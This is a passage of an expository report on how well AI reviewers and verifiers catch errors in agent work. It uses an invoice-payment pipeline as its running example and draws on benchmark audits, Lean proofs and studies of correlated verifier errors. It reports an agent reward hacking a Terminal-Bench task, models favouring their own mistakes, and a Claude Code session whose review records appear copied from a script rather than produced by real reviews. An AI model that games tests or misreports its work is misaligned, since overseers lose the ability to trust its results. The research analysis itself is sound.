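In two of the six tasks it got wrong in the first experiment, the verifier passed a failed attempt based on evidence that the maker had produced. One of these tasks was to recover a damaged database, and the verifier checked the recovered contents against the database that the maker had repaired. This is the same mistake as comparing Crundwell's cheques with her invoices. Switching to a stronger model didn't correct it.

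In two other tasks, the verifier rejected the only successful attempt because it read a requirement too literally. One of these tasks named three software packages, and the verifier rejected a program that also used a standard part of Python. In the last two tasks, the verifier couldn't run the checks that mattered.

Checking one attempt took tens of minutes, while producing it took about three. A company might accept a check that long for a $50,000 payment to a new supplier, but probably not for every routine invoice.

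### When the specification is wrong

The invoice rules at the start of this design require the sum to match the order. For the drills, that rule allows the wrong payment of $4,200 and blocks the correct one of $3,500.

Tests in software benchmarks can reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks taken from real projects. An agent receives a description of a problem and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test can require a particular function name that the description never mentions.

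That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI had picked the tasks most likely to be flawed. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

Wrong solutions can also pass tests. Sun and colleagues found an example in a Terminal-Bench task, which is to write a fast program that calculates a property of a matrix (a grid of numbers). The answer has to satisfy a stated equation. The benchmark's correctness tests reset their random-number generator each time, so they tried only one matrix of each size. The speed test used 100 more of each size but never checked the answers.

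The benchmark had given the program full marks, but Agent-as-a-Verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the equation failed. The standard software library handled the same matrix correctly. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfied the test instead of the task. The agent did keep its method after its own stress test exposed a failure. But the matrix that broke the program contained numbers above 10²³, so an ordinary numerical bug is also a reasonable explanation.

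Tests written by the maker can miss the maker's own mistakes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) points out that code and tests based on the same misreading of a specification can agree with each other and both be wrong.

### What a proof checker settles

People and models can also write mathematical proofs in Lean, the language used for L3M's proofs. A small core program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and earlier results. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds, so a reader can accept a proof from a model she doesn't trust. She still needs to confirm that the proof adds no assumptions of its own and contains no placeholders, since Lean lets an author mark a missing step with "sorry" and continue.

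On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model produced most of the manuscripts. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of the three, and the other two depended on it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

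A reliable check matters more when there are many attempts. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Suppose, for illustration, that 400 attempts produced correct proofs and 3,600 produced wrong ones. A reviewer who accepted every correct proof and 1% of the wrong ones would still accept 36 wrong proofs, about one in twelve of those accepted. A proof checker brings the risk of accepting an invalid step close to zero, which a model reading the manuscripts cannot do.

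However, putting a proof into Lean can take a great deal of work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that grew to 1.2 million lines of Lean. The written version could cite a deep earlier theorem, but Lean's library didn't contain it, so the formal version had to include its full proof.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is interesting or whether readers can learn from the paper. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician quotes a colleague who found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

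### The proof on the page and the proof in the computer

Readers may assume that a Lean proof confirms the written argument beside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why it may not, starting with a school-level example. The claim is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true, because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor can be negative in that range. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. At x = 0 that expression equals −1, while p(0) is 1, so the argument fails. The chatbot used the correct factorisation instead, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is proved, but the argument that the user submitted is still wrong.

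They found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model had solved a famous problem about whether solutions to these equations can break down. One estimate in the written paper bounds a function using four additional derivatives, but the closest Lean version needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean version differ in both the estimate and the method of proving it.

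Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof doesn't establish that the paper's intermediate steps are correct, though they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch may matter little to someone who needs only the final theorem, but a mathematician who borrows an estimate from the paper may be relying on something that nobody has checked.

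OpenAI has also taken different positions on who is responsible for errors. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it published that August with Lean proofs, it accepted responsibility for the proofs' correctness. It described the October manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

### Checking the statement itself

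A proof checker confirms that a statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement is the one people meant. Suppose a company proves that its payment software sends at most one payment for each invoice number. If a supplier then sends the October invoice again under a new number, the company pays twice, even though the theorem is still true.

The company might try "at most one payment for each order" instead. That blocks the duplicate, but it also blocks the $700 owed when the missing ten drills arrive. A better statement is that total payments against an order never exceed the price of the goods the warehouse has recorded as received. This allows $3,500 now and $700 later, and blocks the duplicate. It still depends on the warehouse's count, because a proof about the software can't establish how many drills are on the shelf.

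Someone who knows the business can find these faults without understanding the proof. They need to read the statement and try it on cases whose right answers they know, both ones the software should allow and ones it should refuse. The critic in Agent-as-a-Verifier looks for the same kinds of counterexample, but it is a model and may make the same mistake it is supposed to find.

Having a model translate the company's rules into formal language adds another source of error. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. This is one benchmark, and the reviewers give the lowest certainty rating to seven of their nine main findings. Still, a mistranslated rule can be valid in the formal language, so the proof checker will not detect the error. Errors can also enter through the facts. In Zhou,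 Sheng and colleagues' *FormalJudge* (2026), a language model extracts some of the facts from an agent's record before a solver applies the logic, so a wrongly extracted fact can lead to a valid proof of the wrong verdict.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. They consider this harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Their result is about all possible texts, so an accountant and a programmer can still agree on what one sentence about payments means.

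## How independent a model reviewer is of the model it reviews

A model reviewer can catch a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Suppose the maker misreads a smudged delivery note and counts 60 drills where the warehouse wrote 50. A reviewer that reads 50 will object to paying for 60, and so will one that misreads the note as 30. Designers separate the reviewer from the maker to reduce the chance that both make the same mistake.

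### Ways to separate a reviewer from the maker

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes four kinds of independence, and adds a restriction on information that a designer can combine with any of them:

| Separation | What it means | How it could reduce shared error | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The reviewer starts a new session and never sees the conversation that produced the work | The maker's reasoning does not steer the reviewer towards the same conclusion | The same gaps in knowledge, if it is the same model |
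| Time | The reviewer has no memory of earlier reviews of the same work | It can't build on its own earlier verdict | A tendency to miss the same things every time |
| Structure | The reviewer does not work under the maker | It has less reason to defer | Mistakes it would make without any pressure |
| Model | The reviewer is a different model, usually from another company | Different training may have left different gaps | Overlapping training data, and whatever makes the task hard |
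| Information | The reviewer receives the work without the original request | It has to judge the work itself instead of ticking off requirements | Errors that only show up against the request |

If the reviewer in the invoice pipeline can't see the purchase order, it can't tell that a payment is too large. Withholding the maker's explanation is safer, and Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) give a reason to do it in *Critical or Compliant?*. They showed 800 people a model's reasoning about a moral question, after inserting errors into some versions. Participants noticed fewer errors when the reasoning used confident words such as "definitely", though their trust in the model barely changed. They flagged an error in 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves, but in only 39% of those that left out an important step. Models that took the same test also had the most trouble with omissions.

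The evidence on subordination is thinner. Song describes an earlier pilot in which a worker, a verifier and a director handled a task in turn. When the verifier and director could see the earlier conclusions, they simply confirmed them. The pilot comes from one of Song's own preprints, which has not been peer reviewed.

### Programs written separately can fail together

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and a voter picks the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

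In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, about 126 tests would have had more than one failure.

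The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so attending the same university can't explain them. In one such fault, more than one programmer remembered only one of the two cases in which three points on a radar screen lie on a straight line, which are when the angle between them is 0 degrees and when it is 180 degrees. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

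The experiment covered one small program, and its conclusion is limited. N-version programming may still help, but a calculation that assumes independent failures will overstate the benefit. Supporters of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 opening tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Of the 158 pairs of programs that came from different agent systems and had both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the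 same inputs. The task called for the smallest circle that contains three points. In the most common mistake, many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

Voting still helped, because it removed mistakes that only one program made. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. However, more than half of that single-program average comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, and any two better programs outvote it. At least one in twenty groups failed 419 times each, the most of any group, because two of their programs shared a fault and outvoted the third.

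### Models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the average pair did so in 60% of these cases, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

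Choosing a reviewer from another company helped less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues estimated that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models on the smaller leaderboard, and about 5 points more often on the larger one. In the most unusual case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

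A stronger reviewer can let fewer errors through even if it is more likely to choose the maker's answer when it is wrong, because it is wrong less often. Suppose a maker gets 100 questions wrong. A weak reviewer also gets 50 of them wrong and picks the maker's option in 40% of those cases, so it passes 20 errors. A strong reviewer gets only 25 wrong but picks the maker's option in 60% of those cases, so it passes 15. These invented numbers show why the rate of agreement on wrong answers can't be read as a false acceptance rate.

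Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, and each judge marked another model's answer correct if it matched the judge's own. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted mistakes they had also made. They underrated models more accurate than themselves because they marked right answers wrong when their own answers were wrong. A reviewer weaker than the maker is therefore likely to reject good work. The test used multiple-choice questions, and judges that read the maker's reasoning or looked up records might behave differently.

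### What a fresh session changes

The cheapest way to separate a reviewer is to open a new session with the same model. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, shows why this could work. Tsui gave 14 open models the same error in two forms, once in the user's message and once as the start of the model's own answer. The rest of the text was identical. The measure of the difference is

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected as the model's own ÷ share corrected as the user's)

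The blind spot is the proportional drop in a model's correction rate when errors appear to be its own instead of the user's. If a model corrects 60% of the errors when they appear to be the user's and 21% when they appear to be its own, its blind spot is 1 − 21/60, or 65%. The average was 64.5%. The models could correct many of these errors but didn't when the errors appeared to be their own. Reviewing in a new session should remove this effect, because it presents the maker's work as someone else's.

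Those errors were planted, though. Tsui also collected errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if they came from an outside source. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of the rest may be errors that the models couldn't recognise in any setting, since a new session only helps a model use knowledge it already has.

Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot. In the other models, adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%. Reviewing in a new session will therefore probably help a reasoning model less.

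In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had each of six small open models answer questions about medical images, then judge its own answers in a new session without the earlier conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

The researchers had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them, to find out whether the models were simply lenient. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors, even after accounting for differences in how lenient the reviewers were and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of acceptance were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high for a model's own errors. A reviewer that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

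Jin and colleagues then hid the proposed answer and asked the model to solve the problem again. In 79.0% of the cases where the original answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. Asking a narrower question worked better. The model first identified the smallest visible difference between the proposed answer and a rival one. A fresh session, which saw neither answer, then recorded what the image showed on that point, and a fixed rule compared the record with the proposal. This check withdrew 23.9% of the wrong acceptances, but also 12.1% of the right ones.

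Medical images are a hard case. Jin and colleagues report that the false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical questions than on general ones, so 71.0% is a poor estimate for invoices. They tested only small models, but their study is still the most direct evidence that a reviewer built from the maker's own model tends to accept the maker's particular mistakes.

### An experiment with ten kinds of review

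Song's experiment compares fresh sessions, repeated reviews and outside models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to the run logs, the same model planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Reviewers then searched for errors in 900 sessions, 90 under each of ten conditions. The outside reviewers were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which Song ranks as top-tier, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

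The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its findings that were planted errors. A perfect reviewer would score 100%.

| Reviewer | With the original request | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, in the session that produced the work | 27.1% | – |
| Claude, second review in that session | 21.7% | – |
| Claude, new session | 23.8% | 28.6% |
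| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |

Song compared every condition with Claude in a new session without the request. Only the second review in the original session differed significantly, and it was worse. A new session scored 1.5 percentage points above the original one, which chance could easily explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no advantage over Claude reviewing its own work. Withholding the request seemed to help the weaker outside models but not GPT-5.4. Song did not test those gains for significance, and Flash's gain shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.9 if failed sessions count as zero.

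The outside model made more difference as part of a pair than on its own. In one round of reviews, Claude in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7%), a significant difference with an uncertainty range of 7 to 22 points. Chance affected both totals, since Claude's three rounds found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across all rounds, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

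The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, not because the models were different. In that case, replacing a Claude review with a GPT-5.4 review would help even if the two models had identical blind spots. The closest available check compares the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces of work where that was possible, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The uncertainty range for that gain runs from 2 percentage points worse to 10 better, so Song's data don't show whether Claude's different view added anything. Separating the effect of using different models from that of reviewer ability would require an experiment in which several models each produce work and review both their own and the others'.

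The two models tended to find different errors. Two sessions with different models shared 37% to 46% of the planted errors they found, compared with 52% to 62% for two sessions with the same model. But the two models also missed many of the same errors. If their successes had been unrelated, together they should have found about 64% of the errors, but they found 56.7%. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58.0%.

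GPT-5.4 was much better than Claude on tutorials, with an F1 score of about 42% against 25%, while Claude was slightly ahead on code. By a rough keyword count, about 9% of outside reviewers' mistaken findings came from gaps in their own knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist.

### How far to trust the records

Song discloses that the 360 sessions in which Claude reviewed its own work have no raw output. A Claude Code session ran them and copied the findings into files, and in several rounds all 30 files have the same timestamp. In one round, 92% of the findings appear word for word in the script that wrote the files, so Song could not confirm that they came from real reviews and excluded that round. Song describes the remaining Claude records, which are the baseline for every comparison with an outside model, as unverified. Song also excluded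 14 outside reviews that had crashed or returned unreadable output.

The scoring also has weaknesses. Software matched findings to planted errors by location and keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. A reviewer could get credit for naming the right line even if it misidentified the problem. In the round that produced the headline figure, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English while the list of errors was in Korean, so the software may have missed some of the errors those reviews found. GPT-5.4 ran inside an agent that could read files in its working folder. Song has no record of which folder that was, so GPT-5.4 may have had access to the answer files, though its findings never mention them.

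As an outside check, Song reanalysed published results from ReaLMistake, an older benchmark. A mixed pair found 0.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers than two reviews by the maker's own model, with a range from −1.2 to 2.2. Song treats this as neither confirming nor contradicting the main result because the models and tasks were so different. The gain from 42.7% to 56.7% is a single author's finding from one set of planted errors, so a company should not plan around its size.

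### A different reviewer or a stronger one

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, make the best case for strength. They had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and review each other's solutions and their own. The reviewer could not run the code and had to hand in a final program, either the original or a corrected one. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests:

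| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 gained 13 points by reviewing its own work, so a reviewer doesn't have to be a different model to be useful. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, it repaired 3 programs and broke 13 correct ones. Xiang and colleagues noticed that in harmful reviews the reviewer tended to discard a working method and start again, though they did not count how often. In the invoice pipeline, a verifier can't rewrite a payment, so the same weakness would appear as false rejections. No reviewed combination beat Claude working alone, which suggests that a company should consider a better maker before it adds a reviewer.

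Xiang and colleagues have the same problem as Song. The reviewer that was a different model from GPT-5.5 was also the stronger one, so their study can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a stronger one. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) recommends running the same model twice before attributing any result to a difference between models. In its own trial, reviewers from two companies each found problems that the other missed. But repeated runs of a single model also produce different findings, and only one of the reviewers had permission to run the code, so the trial can't show how much the choice of company mattered.

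The main evidence for using a different model as the reviewer is Jin and colleagues' finding that models favour their own errors. Kim and colleagues' results weaken that case, because they show that strong models from separate companies still share many mistakes. The evidence for choosing a capable reviewer is more consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no clear benefit despite being a different model from the maker, and GPT-5.5 did harm despite being different from Claude. A company that uses only one model reviewer should choose one at least as capable as the maker, and preferably a different model if several candidates are equally capable. For two reviews, pairing the maker's model with a strong outside model looks better than using the maker's model twice, but it is unknown whether the pair beats two reviews by the outside model.

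A new session is worth using because it costs almost nothing and hides the maker's argument from the reviewer, even though Song found no significant gain from it. Song's data don't support asking for another review in the same session. The reviewer should also get a specific question, such as how many drills the warehouse received, instead of a general request to check the payment.

Giving the reviewer different evidence may matter more than giving it a different model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* cites a September 2026 study of 2,880 scenarios. In that study, different models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, while checks using independent sources approved 22.9%. These figures are second-hand and don't show how many safe proposals each method refused. They are consistent with the example of the smudged delivery note, which two excellent models from different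 companies may both misread as 60 drills.

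## What each additional verifier adds

A company whose verifier passes 15% of wrong payments may add a second verifier to catch what the first missed, and a third to catch what is left. This works very well if the verifiers make unrelated mistakes. If they share mistakes, each new verifier catches a smaller share of the remaining errors than the one before, and some make the approved payments less reliable.

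### When verifiers err independently

The calculation is easiest in odds, the number of correct payments for each wrong one. In the earlier hypothetical month, 980 payments were correct and 20 were wrong, so the odds before checking were 49 to 1. The verifier passed 95% of the correct payments and 15% of the wrong ones, which multiplied the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.3, to about 310 to 1.

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, applies this step repeatedly. If *t* is the share of correct outputs that a verifier passes and *a* is its false acceptance rate, then after *k* independent verifiers have all passed an output:

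- odds of correctness = original odds × (*t* ÷ *a*)^*k*

In Aksu's example, the maker is right 55% of the time, and each verifier passes 80% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, so each pass multiplies the odds that an output is correct by 4. Reliability, the share of approved outputs that are correct, rises to 83.0% after one verifier, 95.1% after two and 99.92% after five. But only about 33% of correct outputs (0.8⁵) would pass all five verifiers, so the maker would have to keep trying until one got through.

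A verifier that passes correct and wrong outputs equally often multiplies the odds by 1, so it adds nothing. Independence, the more demanding condition, means that when a payment is wrong, one verifier's approval doesn't make the next verifier's approval any more likely. Aksu also shows that verifiers that all read the same evidence, such as one smudged delivery note, can't collectively do better than the best possible decision from that evidence. Aksu leaves partly independent verifiers as an open problem.

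### Later verifiers face the errors that deceived earlier ones

Han (2026) took up that problem a month later in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. Han's main change was to let the false acceptance rate vary by error, because some mistakes are easy to spot and others get past almost every verifier.

Suppose the maker produces 100 wrong payments, and a verifier has a 10% chance of passing each of 75 obvious errors and a 90% chance of passing each of 25 subtle ones. On average, the first verifier passes 7.5 obvious errors and 22.5 subtle ones, or 30 in total, a false acceptance rate of 30%. Most of the errors that reach a second verifier of the same kind are subtle, so it passes 21 of the 30, rather than the 9 expected from a 30% rate. A third passes about 18 of those 21. The later verifiers are as good as the first, but they pass a larger share of the errors they receive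 because the earlier ones have already removed most of the obvious errors.

The general formula follows from counting what gets through. Let *p* be the chance that an output is correct before anyone checks it, and assume for now that verifiers never refuse correct work. An error that each verifier passes with probability *a* gets past *k* of them with probability *a*^*k*. Let *m* be the average of *a*^*k* over all the maker's errors. Then a share *p* of all outputs is correct and passes, a share (1 − *p*)*m* is wrong and passes, and

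- reliability = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*)

If every error has the same *a*, this gives the same answer as Aksu's formula. With two or more verifiers, more variation in *a* makes *m* larger and reliability lower.

Han measures the variation by the correlation between two verdicts on the same error. It is 0 if all errors are equally likely to pass, and 1 if every error either always passes or never does. In Han's main example, half of the maker's outputs are correct (*p* = 0.5), the average false acceptance rate is 0.3 and the correlation is 0.3. The calculation also needs a shape for the spread of *a* across errors, and Han uses a standard smooth curve, the beta distribution. Starting with 1,000 correct outputs and 1,000 wrong ones, the results are:

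| Verifiers | Share of the errors reaching the last verifier that it passes | Errors left of 1,000 | Reliability | Reliability if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 300 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 153 | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 95 | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 5 | 74% | 49 | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 86% | 18 | 98.2% | 99.9994% |

With five verifiers, *m* is 0.049, so reliability is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.049), or 95.3%. If the verifiers were independent, *m* would be 0.3^5, or 0.0024, and reliability would be 99.8%. A company that assumed independence would expect about 1 in 400 approved outputs to be wrong, but about 1 in 21 would be.

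The two calculations agree for a single verifier, so testing one verifier won't reveal the problem, but they diverge quickly as more are added. Reaching 99.9% reliability would take six checks if the verifiers were independent, but it takes about 65 under Han's assumptions.

### The limit set by errors that nobody catches

Some errors may get past every verifier. If every verifier reads the same forged delivery note, and nothing on it looks wrong, all of them will approve the payment. Han calls the share of such errors the blind-spot mass, and it limits how reliable the pipeline can be.

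Suppose half of the maker's outputs are correct, and 5% of its errors are ones that no verifier of a given kind can catch. Of 1,000 correct outputs and 1,000 wrong ones, an unlimited number of these verifiers would pass all the correct outputs and 50 wrong ones. The share of accepted outputs that are correct can't exceed 1,000 ÷ 1,050, or 95.2%. Together, the verifiers can improve the odds that an accepted output is correct by a factor of at most 20. Three independent verifiers that each accept 30% of wrong outputs would improve the odds by a factor of 37.

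The ceiling also depends on how accurate the maker is. If 98% of proposed payments are correct, as in the hypothetical month, only 1 of the 20 wrong payments is in the blind spot, and the ceiling is about 99.9%. Improving the maker raises the ceiling, which adding verifiers of the same kind can't do.

A different kind of check can also raise the ceiling. If a comparison with the warehouse's own count caught 80% of the 50 errors in the blind spot and refused no correct payments, 10 errors would remain, and the ceiling would rise from 95.2% to 99.0%. Han's formula doesn't directly describe a mixture like this one, because it treats all the verifiers as equally likely to pass a given error. Once the correlation is high, Han recommends spending on different models, evidence or tools instead of adding more of the same.

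Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured a similar ceiling by giving 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, with an uncertainty range of 3.0% to 8.1%. No method of choosing among their answers could have been right on those 17. A statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models failed together predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.1% to 2.3% of problems. Chen also proves that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations can't determine how often all of them fail, so someone has to count those cases directly. The 5.2% isn't an estimate of the blind spot in a payment pipeline, because these models were solving problems rather than checking work, and the figure is a share of all problems rather than of one maker's errors.

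### When another verifier does harm

Verifiers also refuse some correct work, and when all of them must approve, each additional verifier can block more of it. If five verifiers each independently refuse 10% of correct payments, about 41% of correct payments will be refused by at least one verifier.

Extra verifiers can also lower the reliability of what they approve. Han gives an example in which half of the outputs are correct and each verifier passes an average of 67% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. That looks like a useful verifier. But few correct outputs are almost certain to pass, while a larger share of errors are. As the chain grows, it loses correct outputs faster than those hardest errors:

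| Verifiers | Correct outputs left of 1,000 | Wrong outputs left of 1,000 | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 | 300 | 69.0% |
| 5 | 181 | 49 | 78.7% |
| 20 | 10 | 6 | 62.3% |

Reliability peaks at five verifiers. The fifth passes 75% of the correct outputs it receives and 74% of the wrong ones, so it still helps slightly. The sixth passes 76% of the correct ones and 78% of the wrong ones, so it lowers reliability. If the verifiers were independent, reliability would rise steadily, to 98.2% with five and almost 100% with twenty.

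A new verifier improves reliability only if, among outputs that have already passed the others, it passes correct ones more often than wrong ones. Its average error rates over all outputs don't show whether it does. For example, every verifier might flag an unusual but valid invoice, such as one in a foreign currency, yet pass a well-made forgery.

False rejections may also be concentrated in a few verifiers. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check the work of agents. Between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections came from programs that rejected every test case for their task, correct or not. In one batch of 222 programs, 68 to 75 did this, depending on the test conditions. If a chain requires every verifier to approve, one such program blocks the task. Before adding a verifier, a company should confirm that it approves at least some correct payments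 of each kind.

### Estimating the correlation from two verdicts

Han shows how to estimate the correlation from records a company can collect. It gathers outputs of its own maker that it knows to be wrong, runs the verifier twice on each in separate sessions, and counts how often it passes the same error both times. Then:

- correlation = (share passed both times − *A*²) ÷ (*A* × (1 − *A*))

Here *A* is the average share of errors passed in one run. Suppose the verifier checks 1,000 wrong payments twice and passes 30% of them each time. If its verdicts were independent, about 90 payments would pass both times. If 153 do, the correlation is (0.153 − 0.09) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7), or 0.3. If the same 300 payments pass both times, the correlation is 1. Any fixed rule that passes some errors and stops others also has a correlation of 1, so running it twice adds nothing.

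The errors used to test the verifiers have to come from the maker itself, because a verifier may catch another model's mistakes more easily. Jin and colleagues found this for models that judge their own answers. The company also needs repeated verdicts on correct outputs to predict whether false rejections will make a longer chain harmful.

Two verdicts per error are enough to estimate the correlation between verifiers, but not the maximum reliability that adding verifiers can reach. Suppose 11.4% of errors get past every verifier, and each verifier passes any other error 21% of the time. The average false acceptance rate and the correlation are both still 0.3, as in Han's main example. But five verifiers give 89.7% reliability instead of 95.3%, and adding more can't raise it above 89.8%.

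Finding the blind spot takes many more verdicts. In one of Han's simulations, a verifier always passed the same tenth of the errors. In another, it passed that tenth 97% of the time. The two simulations gave almost the same results with five verdicts on each error, and differed clearly only with 50.

All of Han's tests use synthetic data. With a true correlation of 0.30, two verdicts on each of 4,000 simulated errors gave an estimate of 0.274. A curve fitted to eight verdicts per error predicted 95.4% reliability for five verifiers, and the true value was 95.3%. These results show that the method can recover numbers Han put into a simulation, but not that real verifiers behave like the simulated ones. Han knew of no measurement from a real maker and its chain of verifiers.

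### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Measurements from real models are available for related questions. They usually express correlation as an effective number, which is how many independent verdicts would give an average as precise as the correlated ones do. For *n* verdicts with an average correlation *r*:

- effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With no correlation, eight verdicts count as eight. With a correlation of 1, they count as one.

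Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how correlated a verifier's errors are across answers to the same mathematics problem. GRPO is a training method in which a model answers each problem several times, and a verifier's scores determine which answers the training reinforces. Xin collected 24,998 groups of eight answers from a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and checked them with rules that compare each answer with the known solution. The correlation between verifier errors within a group was 0.53, so eight samples provide as much information as about 1.7 independent ones (8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53)).

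The 0.53 can't go into Han's formula because it comes from one verifier judging eight answers, not eight verifiers judging one answer. Xin also doesn't separate mistakes the verifier repeats across answers from differences in difficulty between problems. The correlation depended on the form of the answer, and was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. An invoice verifier may likewise misread every invoice with a particular layout. Eight test invoices from one supplier would then reveal much less about the verifier's error rate than eight from different suppliers.

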